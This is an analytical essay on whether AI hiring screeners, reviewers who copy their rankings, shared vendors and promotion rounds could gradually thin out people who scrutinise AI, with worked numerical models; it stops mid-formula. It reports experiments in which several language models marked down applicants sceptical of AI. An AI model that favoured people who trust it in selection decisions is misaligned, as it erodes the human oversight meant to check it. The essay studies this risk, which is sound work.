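Most applicants don't seem to mind an AI interviewer when it is convenient. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that when applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines could choose their interviewer, 78% of the roughly 13,000 who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI was available at any time, including immediately after the invitation. The share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among walk-in applicants.

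Attitudes to AI played a smaller part. Among applicants who expected AI to benefit them at work, 77% chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to harm them. This relationship was statistically significant only after adjusting for other characteristics. About 19% of all survey respondents expected harm. Together, these figures imply that people who expected harm made up about 17% of those who chose the AI and 25% of those who chose a human.

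The people who chose the AI also did slightly worse on tests. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in language and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills, while those who chose a human averaged 3.37 and 49.8. An employer could use the choice itself as a clue to ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a paper about this, *Choice as Signal* by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, which appears to draw on the same experiment. They modelled three situations:

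- The employer ignores the choice. Applicants gain from picking the interviewer who flatters them, and the employer hires more people, including more poor matches.
- The employer uses the choice, and applicants don't know. Hiring becomes more accurate, which helps able applicants and hurts weaker ones.
- Both sides know. Employers and able applicants gain slightly, and weaker applicants are still worse off than if chance had assigned the interviewer.

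In the Philippine data, an employer that treated the choice as a sign of ability would favour people who chose a human, and so would hire a few more pessimists about AI, whereas the usual worry is that it would hire fewer. But pessimism is weak evidence that someone would scrutinise AI. A customer service worker, for example, may expect AI to harm her because she thinks it works well enough to replace her.

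When applicants had no choice of interviewer, 5% ended the AI interview because they were unwilling to talk to an AI, so outright refusal could have changed the pool only slightly. If half of the applicants were careful checkers, and so was everyone who refused, careful checkers would still make up about 47% of those who stayed. Refusal might be more common among experienced auditors, who have more jobs to choose from than applicants for entry-level posts.

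### Telling the machine what it wants to hear

Applicants who stay may describe themselves differently to an AI than to a person. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, who generally presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them. In one study, people imagined applying to a college and rated their approach to a task on a seven-point scale. Those facing an AI averaged 6.00 for analytical thinking and 4.20 for intuition, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 for those facing a person. Participants believed that AI values analytical qualities more than people do, and this belief accounted for part of the difference.

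The researchers also invited freelancers to apply for an event planner job in two versions, one assessed by an AI and the other by a recruiter. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), averaging 4.41 in the AI version and 4.02 in the recruiter version, although the platform could not guarantee random assignment. In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, the same researchers write that combining human and AI assessment weakened the tendency but did not remove it.

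If applicants adapt to what they think an AI values, some will hide their doubts about AI. Nobody in these studies had a reason to, since the questions were about thinking style. But the woman who rechecked the refusals could easily guess that an AI screener would prefer a letter about efficiency. If applicants like her left out their doubts, the sceptic penalty would be weaker. If half of the careful checkers in the first example wrote like the other applicants and did as well as them, careful checkers would make up 47% of the shortlist instead of 43%.

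This assumes that someone who hides her scepticism to get a job will still act on it afterwards, and that sceptics adapt as readily as enthusiasts. Goergen and colleagues provide some support for the second assumption. They measured attitudes to AI at least four days before one of their experiments, and these attitudes did not significantly change how much people adapted. The drawback for an employer who wants strict overseers is that applicants' statements become less informative, so it has to test how well applicants check instead.

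### What employers ask for

Human recruiters also reward AI skills, so a workforce can shift towards AI users even when no AI screens applicants. Stephany and colleagues showed recruiters 22,195 pairs of CVs and found that AI skills raised the chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. Candidates who claimed these skills without a certificate did nearly as well as those with one from a company or university, so recruiters may be rewarding willingness to use AI as much as ability. The main exception was office assistants without a degree, for whom a university certificate in AI made a large difference.

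A field experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Do AI skills improve employment chances?*, Danilov, Firpo and Niemann (2024) sent invented résumés to 1,185 entry-level job advertisements in the UK in 2021. Half of the résumés listed AI skills such as machine learning. Employers responded positively to 16.2% of these and 13.4% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then showed the résumés to 771 people with hiring experience. More than 95% remembered which one mentioned AI, and they expected it to receive more invitations. Recruiters may therefore overestimate how much they value AI skills when they aren't making a real hiring decision. This could also apply to the experiment by Stephany and colleagues, whose participants chose between fictitious people.

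The two results are closer than they look. Two equal candidates would each be chosen half the time, so a gain of 8 to 15 points means about 16% to 30% more invitations. The increase in the UK study, from 13.4% to 16.2%, is 21%. Danilov and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 5.6 points or more, so their study was too small to distinguish a 2.8-point gain from none. They found at least twice as many positive responses with AI skills in marketing and engineering, but lower rates in IT. With six types of job and about 200 applications for each, some such differences are likely to arise by chance. The study also predates ChatGPT, and demand for AI skills has grown a lot since.

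Neither experiment tested what employers think of people who doubt AI. An applicant who lists "testing language models for errors" has an AI skill but may not doubt AI, and Danilov and colleagues' invented candidates might have been strict or careless checkers. Researchers could test whether human recruiters impose a sceptic penalty by showing them the introductions that Mao and colleagues gave to language models. If the recruiters marked down the sceptical versions as often as the models did, replacing an AI screener with people would do little to reduce that penalty.

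Some company leaders have also decided to judge current employees on their use of AI. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told employees in April 2025 that using AI well was a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Meta told its staff later that year that "AI-driven impact" would count in their reviews from 2026. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had dismissed engineers who, without good reason, missed a deadline for trying AI coding tools.

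How such rules affect scrutiny depends on what the employer counts. Someone who asks an AI for a draft and corrects four errors in it has used AI as much as a colleague who sends the draft off unread, so an employer that counts logins would rate them equally. Counting finished documents would favour the colleague, at least until a customer found the errors. The person who made the corrections would do better if the employer counted errors caught before release. An employer can therefore require everyone to use AI without selecting against people who check its output.

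### Who leaves

Departures change the makeup of a staff as hiring does, and the covariance formula from the beginning applies if *w* is an employee's chance of staying. Suppose the insurer employs 100 careful checkers and 100 others. If 15 of the careful group and 10 of the others leave in a year, the careful share of the remaining staff falls from 50% to just under 49%. Replacements could easily make up for this in a large department, but in a team of three people who approve AI tools, one resignation can remove most of the scrutiny.

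Prominent critics have left AI companies over such disagreements. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competing developer, to do similar work. His case shows that a critic's departure can weaken oversight in one organisation and strengthen it in another. If the insurer's head of risk leaves in frustration and joins the regulator, she may have more authority over AI tools than she had at the insurer, but if she leaves the profession, no other organisation gains the oversight that the insurer loses.

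A few well-known resignations can't show whether critics leave more often than other people. To find out, an employer would need to know how well people checked AI before they left. The insurer could use its yearly test with planted errors to compare the scores of people who resigned, were dismissed or stayed, within the same kind of job and at similar pay. Exit interviews are a weaker source, because people who need a reference have an incentive to cite family reasons instead of criticizing their employer.

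The same records would show whether careful checkers are passed over for promotion. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership's article, companies such as IBM and Hilton use AI in promotion as well as hiring. If careful checkers at such a company were rarely promoted, the cause might be the software or a manager who resented them for delaying his project, so it matters who or what wrote their assessments.

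Critics can also stay in their jobs but stop objecting. An engineer who has watched colleagues lose their jobs for ignoring AI tools may still notice an error and decide not to report it. Her score on a private test would stay the same, but oversight capacity would fall. The insurer could detect this by comparing how many planted errors people find in a private test with how many they report to their managers during ordinary work.

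### Separating the screener from everything else

To find out how much an AI screener contributes, an employer has to measure, at every stage, how well people check AI output, and compare the results with those of human screening. Suppose the insurer does this and randomly assigns its vacancies to AI or human screening. The figures below are invented.

| Share of careful checkers among | AI screening | Human screening |
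| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified people who see the advertisement | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants | 48% | 50% |
| People hired | 45% | 48% |
| People still employed after two years | 42% | 45% |

Five of the eight points lost in the AI column are also lost under human screening, because recruiters prefer other candidates and careful checkers leave more often. Two more are lost because some people did not apply once they knew about the AI. The last point comes from the screener's choices, which lower the figure by three points, compared with two for the human recruiters' choices. A different AI screener could recover that point but would not bring back the people who did not apply.

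Even this comparison is approximate, since the two methods start from different applicants. A better design has both evaluate the same people, as Avery and colleagues did in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They varied what applicants believed about the evaluator, then had both an AI tool and professional recruiters score all 1,019 completed interviews. This separates applicants' reactions from evaluators' preferences. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and differences in who applied could not have caused that gap. The researchers could have compared careful and careless checkers in the same way if they had tested applicants' checking.

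An AI screener that marks down sceptics may also be doing roughly what the employer requested, for example if the insurer's advertisement asks for someone "passionate about AI". As with the ministry's grant proposals, the insurer could compare assessments made with and without that phrase. If both the AI and the recruiters rate careful checkers higher without it, replacing the AI would not solve the problem.

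## Whether human reviewers and other employers correct the screening

If an AI screener ranks careful checkers too low, a recruiter who reviews the ranking can overrule it. Recruiters seem to undo part of a screener's bias when they can consider candidates outside its list, but people choosing quickly between similar candidates largely copy its ranking. Other employers can also hire the people a recruiter turns down, which helps most when their screeners make different mistakes.

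In one survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review.

### Reviewing a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of such reviews, which concerned race. They asked people recruited online to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white and two were from another group (Asian, Black or Hispanic). These four were equally qualified, and the fifth plainly lacked the qualifications. Participants had four minutes per job. They first chose without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on tests of real language models. At the severe level, the AI recommended both candidates from one group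 and neither from the other.

The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 scenarios. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

| Simulated AI | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recommendation | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
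| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People chose both groups about equally without a biased AI, but when the AI was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. The often-quoted 90% figure applies only to severe bias in well-paid jobs. In low-paid jobs, people sided with the severely biased AI about 85% of the time.

The 90% is also easy to mistake for the preferred group's share of the places. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, and "favoured" refers to the group with two. Even if everyone had followed the AI, the preferred group would have received only two thirds of the places. It received about 63% in the 90% condition, compared with half under an unbiased choice.

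Participants also lost nothing by following the AI, since the four candidates were equally good. In this respect the experiment resembles Mao and colleagues' comparison of two versions of the same résumé, where the sceptic penalty was largest. Reviewers who can see that a low-ranked applicant is better may well overrule the ranking. Professionals may also read more carefully than these participants, who picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios. (Wilson and colleagues excluded those scenarios.)

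Few things weakened the AI's influence. Neither hiring experience nor knowing about the use of AI in recruitment made a detectable difference, and a low opinion of the AI reduced its influence only sometimes. Among people who called its recommendations unimportant, severe bias in line with common stereotypes changed choices by only 4% on average, while severe bias against those stereotypes changed them by 49%. The researchers suggest that people resist a bias when they recognise it, and that the bias in line with stereotypes was easier to recognise.

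Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. In several comparisons, their choices were about 13% less stereotypical than those of people who took the test afterwards. But this difference was measured across all conditions combined, and the analysis doesn't clearly show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI.

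The results on whether reviewers recognize bias are discouraging for the applicant who rechecked every automated refusal. Most recruiters know that software can discriminate by race, but few would wonder whether a list of recommended risk managers had too few people who doubt AI.

### Recruiters who can search for themselves

Data from working recruiters look better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI recommends 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can use or skip this list and can then search the database themselves. On average they view 106 CVs and contact 23 people.

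The researchers compared women's chance of selection with men's. A ratio of 1 means that both had the same chance.

| Who made the selection | Women's chance relative to men's |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list: people chosen from it | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who used the list: people found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |
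| Recruiters who used the list: everyone contacted | 0.85 |

In the searches where recruiters used the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71. The recruiters raised it to 0.85, closing about half the gap to parity, even though the system hid candidates' names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for variety, consciously or not. Another possibility is that they used different criteria from the AI's, which happened to disadvantage women less. If so, a recruiter could reduce a bias against sceptics without noticing it, as long as her own judgement didn't share that bias.

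The comparison has two weaknesses. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the search, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from differences between the jobs. The ratios also use everyone in the database as the baseline, including people unsuited to the vacancy. A month with many advertisements for electricians would lower the ratio even if every choice was fair. The rise from 0.71 to 0.85 is more trustworthy, because both figures come from the same vacancies.

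Better AI screeners could make such corrections rarer. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua on recruiters who "fall asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters gained from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. Employers also have a reason to discourage managers from overruling the AI. Aka and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and co-authors, which found that managers who overruled an algorithm's recommendations hired people who performed worse. If a company tells managers to trust the ranking, it will usually hire better people but lose the chance to correct the ranking's mistakes.

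### Applicants the reviewer never sees

The Danish recruiters did best when they searched beyond the AI's list. The insurer's recruiter stops after the top 30, so she never considers the applicant in 51st place.

A reviewer who chooses fairly from a skewed shortlist will, on average, reproduce the skew. In the earlier example, 30 careful checkers and 40 others reached the shortlist, so 43% of an unbiased recruiter's hires would be careful checkers on average. To get back to 50%, she would have to choose careful checkers at a rate a third higher than the others, which would be a bias in the opposite direction. Even then, the 70 careful checkers whom the screener rejected would stay rejected, including any who were better than the 30 it passed.

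Recruiters with fewer applications do shortlist lower-ranked applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research on smaller pools in which recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. The positions in the paper's own study drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. Such large pools are becoming more common. Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

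### When employers share a screener

An applicant whom one insurer screens out can still apply to another. If the second insurer hires them, it gains the oversight that the first loses, as happens when a critic changes employers. Screening changes which posts careful checkers hold but, at least in the short run, not how many there are in the labour market. A rival might even profit from the first insurer's mistake by hiring good overseers whom nobody else wants, if it can recognise them and AI errors harm it enough to make hiring them worthwhile.

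This correction is weaker in an algorithmic monoculture, where many employers use the same or similar software and so make the same errors. Suppose a careful checker applies to five insurers that each reject 70% of applicants. Her chance of getting through at least once is 83% if their errors are independent, but 30% if all five use the same ranking.

Suppose every screener is slightly biased against people like her and rejects them 73% of the time. With five independent screeners, her chance of passing at least one falls from 83% to 79%, a loss of about one twentieth. With a single shared screener, it falls from 30% to 27%, a loss of one tenth. Having several independent screeners therefore partly protects her even if they all share the bias.

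Monoculture can also make hiring worse overall, even when the shared software is better than the recruiters it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a simple market in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own recruiters, it gets their first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. Under the proof's conditions, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, so the second firm gains from having a separate ranking.

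A small example shows the result. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. In a recruiter's ranking, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely, so recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time. With a factor of 0.46 instead of a half, the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Then

both firms use their own recruiters: total value hired = 2.48

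both firms use the algorithm: total value hired = 2.47

Each firm still does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it and end up slightly worse off than if neither did.

The loss in this example is about half a percent, and a much more accurate algorithm would turn it into a gain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of a hiring market and also concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that model. But employers can hire good people on average and still repeatedly reject the same individuals, which could keep careful checkers out of a whole industry.

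### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues looked for such repeated rejections in the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and trust. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The researchers count the rest as rejected because employers rarely considered them further.

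Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, while independent decisions would have produced almost no such cases. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so they could not be rejected repeatedly.

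Part of the pattern is unavoidable. Applicants kept their game results for 330 days, so every model scored them on much the same data during that time. Some may also have been poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would have rejected. The researchers had no independent measure of ability, so they could not tell these people from good candidates with unlucky scores.

The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline and co-authors sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. Stanford HAI presents this contrast as a sign that concentration among vendors matters. But Kline and co-authors had designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing. Even companies that agreed completely about what makes a good applicant would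 have looked independent, because the applicants differed little in quality. The contrast therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between people.

Because software, unlike a recruiter, can assess the same person for hundreds of jobs, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. But when they limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

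The problem may be larger or smaller with language models than these results suggest. Pymetrics trained its models on different employers' staff, so the models differed from one another. A vendor that uses one language model for all its clients has fewer sources of variation, though job descriptions and instructions still differ. Switching vendors may not help much either, since all seven language models in Mao and colleagues' experiment marked down the sceptic. But differences between real candidates nearly obscured that penalty, and a sceptic with strong qualifications would pass most screeners anyway.

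### Could better hiring raise scrutiny?

Even an uncorrected bias might do little harm if AI screening improves hiring in other ways. The larger experiment by Aka and colleagues offers some evidence that it does. The researchers randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for the developer job to an AI track or a conventional one. The final interviewers met 35 people from each track without knowing which track each person had come from. They passed 54% of the people from the AI track and 34% of those from the conventional track.

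That is 19 people compared with 12. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 12 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 40 points. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points, with a similar standard error. In a follow-up on LinkedIn five months later, 23% of the people who had passed the AI interview had found a new job, compared with 18% of those with top marks in the conventional track.

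Recruiters in the conventional track also used software, which gave them a score for each résumé. The trial therefore compared two kinds of automated screening, and the AI interview may have done better because it tested skills that applicants only list on a résumé. The trial doesn't show how either method would compare with a recruiter who reads every application unaided.

Better developers are probably better at finding mistakes in AI-written code, so screening that selects for skill could improve checking even if it is biased against sceptics. Suppose screening raises the average skill of new staff by 0.2 standard deviations, and people one standard deviation more skilled check 0.3 standard deviations better. Checking then improves by 0.06 standard deviations. Suppose also that sceptics check 0.5 standard deviations better than trusting people. If the bias lowers sceptics' share of new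 staff from 50% to 45%, checking worsens by 0.025 and the net effect is positive. If their share falls to a third, as it could with the most biased model in the hiring experiment, checking worsens by about 0.08 and the net effect is slightly negative. The shares are rough estimates, and the other numbers are guesses.

The AI interview in the trial also tended to favour younger applicants with less experience. The third of applicants who gained most in rank from it had worked for 2.7 years on average, compared with 5.6 years for the third who lost most. Less experienced people may have seen fewer systems fail and so be less inclined to expect failure, or they may know the newest tools and their faults better. Testing whether applicants caught planted errors would have shown which is true.

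### Would anyone notice?

A more general objection is that hiring is too visible for such a drift to go unnoticed. Companies care a lot about whom they employ, and no board would let software appoint or dismiss its senior managers without watching closely. On this view, AI could gain influence more easily through decisions that attract less attention, such as which supplier gets a contract or which customer's account is frozen.

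The objection is convincing for the most senior posts. A board choosing a chief executive reads every serious application, and the candidates are well known enough for someone to ask why a prominent critic of AI isn't among them. The objection is less convincing for the auditors, claims reviewers and graders whom companies hire by the dozen or the thousand. Also, even though everyone at the insurer can see who got the job, they can't tell from that one decision that the screener leans against people who check AI.

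The screener's lean against AI sceptics is very hard to detect in a single decision. With GPT-4o as the screener, attitude to AI decided only about 6% of contests between different candidates. The rejected sceptic nearly always had some other weakness, and the successful candidate had strengths. A manager who reviewed the case would conclude, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

The pattern would show up only across many decisions, and only if somebody had recorded the trait. Suppose the insurer knew that half of its applicants were careful checkers and wanted to know whether the share among new staff had dropped to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, it would need to test about 780 new employees, which would take 39 years if it hired 20 overseers a year. Over that time, staff might also come to trust AI more because people in general do, which would hide the screener's effect.

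There are no figures on applicants' attitudes to AI, and people can easily miss a pattern even in a trait that employers record, such as race. Across all positions combined, pymetrics' software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, and US guidelines call for scrutiny when it falls below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data fell below that threshold for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. An earlier analysis by the company's researchers had used the pooled figures and found no cause for concern.

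Software makes a hidden bias easier to find once someone suspects it, because the insurer can rerun last year's applications without the remarks about checking AI and compare the results.

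## How a small preference adds up over many selections

A preference that the insurer would need decades to detect in its own hiring can still affect who oversees AI, because people go through selection more than once. A head of risk may have won a university place, a first job and two promotions before applying for the post. If each of those selections slightly favoured candidates who trust AI, the effects would compound. The total effect depends more on how many selections each person goes through, and on whether the applicant pool changes along with the staff, than on how many years the preference lasts.

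### Several rounds for the same people

Suppose a share *p* of candidates trust AI and the rest are sceptical, and each place goes to the winner of a contest between two random candidates. Both are trusting with probability *p*², and a trusting person then gets the place whatever the screener prefers. The pair is mixed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If each side wins half of the ties, the trusting candidate wins a mixed contest with probability (1 + *s*)/2, where *s* is the signed preference score written as a fraction. The trusting share among the winners is then

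*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + *s*)/2 = *p* + *s* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The winners become the candidates in the next round, and the same step applies again. The table starts from an even split and uses three of the scores that Mao and colleagues measured between different candidates for the same job.

| Screener | *s* | Trusting after one round | Trusting after five rounds | Rounds to reach 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
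| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0054 | 50.1% | 50.7% | about 400 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0574 | 51.4% | 57.1% | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1936 | 54.8% | 72.9% | 11 |

As a rule of thumb, each round multiplies the odds that a successful candidate is trusting by about e^*s*. Nobody goes through 38 rounds of selection, so a score like GPT-4o's would shrink the group of sceptics somewhat but not eliminate it. GPT-4o's score for two versions of the same résumé is much higher and would produce a trusting share above 99% after five rounds, but that score does not describe competition between real candidates.

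If sceptics are already rare, their share falls by fewer percentage points but by a larger proportion. With GPT-4o's score, sceptics who start at 10% of candidates fall to 7.6% after five rounds, a loss of nearly a quarter.

The calculation assumes that people's attitudes never change, that everyone states them openly and that every round has the same *s*. Relaxing these assumptions usually weakens the effect. GPT-4o's 57% falls to 53% if AI takes part in only two of the five rounds, and to about 53% if half of the sceptics write like trusting candidates.

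The table assumes that each round judges people afresh, as when an employee's new rating reflects only her latest projects. If ratings never changed, five rounds of paired contests would select the best-rated of 32 people, and the trusting bonus would count once instead of five times. If GPT-4o's preference is worth about a tenth of a standard deviation, as in the earlier bell-curve estimate, the winner would then be trusting 55% of the time.

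Fiercer competition, by contrast, strengthens the effect. If ten people compete for each place instead of two, the same bonus brings the share of trusting people to about 69% after five rounds, because more of the contests at the top are close. This case may be more realistic for senior posts.

Boards that decide by majority magnify the shift further. Mao and colleagues describe a loop in which biased screening leads to uniformly trusting boards, and each board in their simulation has five members with the same attitude. Uniformly trusting boards would be rare if preferences between different candidates were the only cause. If 57% of candidates were trusting, five random members would all be trusting 6% of the time, compared with 3% for an even split. A majority would be trusting 63% of the time instead of 50%. With Claude 3 Haiku's score, all five would be trusting 21% of the time and a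 majority 87% of the time.

### Hiring from outside

Hiring year after year is different from promoting the same people again and again. Suppose the insurer replaces a share *d* of its overseers each year and draws the newcomers from an outside pool in which a share *q* trust AI. If *x* is the trusting share of the current staff, next year's share is

(1 − *d*) × *x* + *d* × [*q* + *s* × *q*(1 − *q*)]

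The trusting share of the staff stops changing when *x* equals the expression in square brackets. With an evenly split pool, it settles at 50.1%, 51.4% or 54.8% for the three screeners, the same as the share among people selected in a single round. It does not drift towards 100%, because newcomers come from the same pool every year. Turnover affects only how quickly the share settles. If 15% of the staff leave each year, half of the change happens in just over four years.

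A 1.4-point shift would also be undetectable in any single department, because among 20 overseers, chance alone typically moves the trusting share by about 11 points in either direction. Across a thousand departments that used the same screener, the chance variation would average out and the shift would remain.

Most large employers both hire from outside and promote from within, so the effect of a small preference builds up from level to level but not from year to year. Clifton, Hill and colleagues (2019) found this for a constant bias against women in *Mathematical model of gender bias and homophily in professional hierarchies*. Whatever its starting point, the simulated organisation settled into the same pattern, with fewer women at each higher level.

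People who are passed over for promotion may also accumulate at lower levels. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) found that women made up more than half of the lowest level of managers in its simulated companies, because relatively more of them stayed there. If promotion disadvantaged careful checkers in the same way, the insurer might have plenty of them correcting individual AI outputs but too few among the managers who approve whole systems.

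### When the staff influence the next selection

The outside pool keeps the shift small only if *q* and *s* stay the same. A trusting staff might change *s* by writing the screener's instructions, or by choosing people like themselves from its shortlist. Suppose the score rises in a straight line with the trusting share:

*s* = *s*₀ + *k*(*x* − ½)

Here *s*₀ is the score when the staff are evenly split, and *k* measures how much the staff's own make-up matters. With an evenly split applicant pool, the staff settle where

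*x* − ½ = (*s*₀/4) / (1 − *k*/4)

Without feedback, *k* is zero and the shift is *s*₀/4, as before. A preference score must lie between −1 and 1, so *k* can't exceed 2 and feedback can at most double the shift. This limit applies even to staff who always choose their own kind, because half of all random pairs from an even pool contain two people of the same kind, leaving them no choice.

Weaker feedback adds very little. Suppose the preference disappears when nobody on the staff trusts AI and is twice its usual strength when everyone does. The shift then grows from 1.44 to 1.48 percentage points with GPT-4o's score, and from 4.8 to 5.4 points with Claude 3 Haiku's.

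A large panel that votes by majority can break the limit, because the majority gets its way in every decision. If 60% of the staff are trusting, a random panel of seven has a trusting majority 71% of the time. Suppose that when two candidates differ, the panel always chooses the one who shares the majority's attitude. With three or five members, the staff still return to an even split after a disturbance. With seven, they end up either about 35% or about 65% trusting, depending on which side led early. This requires an extreme preference, and even a panel of 101 people would not produce two stable outcomes if its preference were only as strong as the largest in the table.

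### When the applicant pool follows the staff

A more serious possibility is that the applicant pool changes with the staff, because people may apply to a department, or stay away, when they hear it is full of AI enthusiasts. Suppose the trusting share of applicants moves away from 50% by nine tenths as much as the staff's share does, so that a department with 60% trusting staff attracts 59% trusting applicants. With GPT-4o's score, the staff then settle at about 64% trusting instead of 51%. If the applicants' share always matches the staff's, the pool no longer offsets the preference, and the trusting share keeps rising towards 100%.

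The drift would be slow. With 15% turnover and GPT-4o's score, the trusting share would take almost 130 years to rise from 50% to 75%. With Claude 3 Haiku's score, it would take about 38 years. Over such periods, changes in AI and in public opinion would probably affect the share far more than the screener would.

Clifton and colleagues modelled how the gender mix of staff might affect the gender mix of applicants. In their model, people decide whether to apply for promotion by comparing their gender's share of the level above with its share of their own level. A parameter λ sets how strongly they react to the difference. If women's share is ten percentage points higher in the level above than in their own, women are e^(0.1λ) times as likely as men to apply.

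In an example with six academic levels and no bias in promotion, a λ of 2 led to equal numbers of men and women. With a λ of 3, women's share kept rising and falling around one half. With a λ of 5, the hierarchy ended up with nearly all men or nearly all women, depending on where it started. The ten-point difference makes women 1.22 times as likely as men to apply at a λ of 2 and 1.65 times as likely at a λ of 5, so a fairly modest difference in how people react can change the outcome.

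When the researchers fitted the model to 16 real hierarchies, engineering and nursing showed strong signs of this self-sorting, while medicine and law showed little of it and seemed headed for equal numbers. These fits are only suggestive, because the researchers had to guess how quickly people leave each level and typically had about ten data points for each parameter.

Attitudes to AI will probably produce weaker sorting than gender does. An applicant can see roughly how many of a company's leaders are women, but not how many are sceptical of AI. She might still learn about the culture from advertisements, former employees or the chief executive's posts. In *Agent-based models of the cultural evolution of occupational gender roles*, Cross, Boothroyd and Jefferson argue that learning from who already does a job can separate groups even if the job itself suits neither group better.

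### Screeners that learn from past hires

Retraining can have the same effect as a changing pool. Some hiring tools, such as those of pymetrics, learn what to look for from the employer's current staff. Suppose a tool weights each kind of applicant by their share of the staff divided by their share of the pool. If trusting people make up 60% of the staff and 50% of the pool, they get a weight of 60/50, or 1.2, and sceptics get 40/50, or 0.8. The new hires are then 60% trusting, like the staff. The tool adds no preference of its own, but it preserves any existing imbalance, so a small extra preference makes the mix of staff keep drifting.

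A tool that exaggerates the staff's existing leaning can push a department toward one extreme or the other. Suppose applicants are evenly split between those who trust AI and those who don't, and the tool weights each group by the square of its share of current staff. A department that is 55% trusting then hires newcomers who are 60% trusting, and with repeated hiring and retraining it moves toward having only trusting staff. A department that started at 45% would move toward having none. The tool could have this effect without detecting attitudes directly, for example by favoring a way of writing that trusting staff share.

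An employer can break this loop by training the tool on how well people do the job. If the insurer trained it to predict how many planted errors a new employee will find, the tool would no longer favor trusting applicants just because the current staff are trusting. It would favor them only if trusting employees found more errors.

### From attitude to scrutiny

A shift in attitude lowers scrutiny only to the extent that the two are correlated. If attitude is the only route by which the screener affects scrutiny, and the relationship is roughly linear, then

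change in scrutiny = *r* × change in attitude

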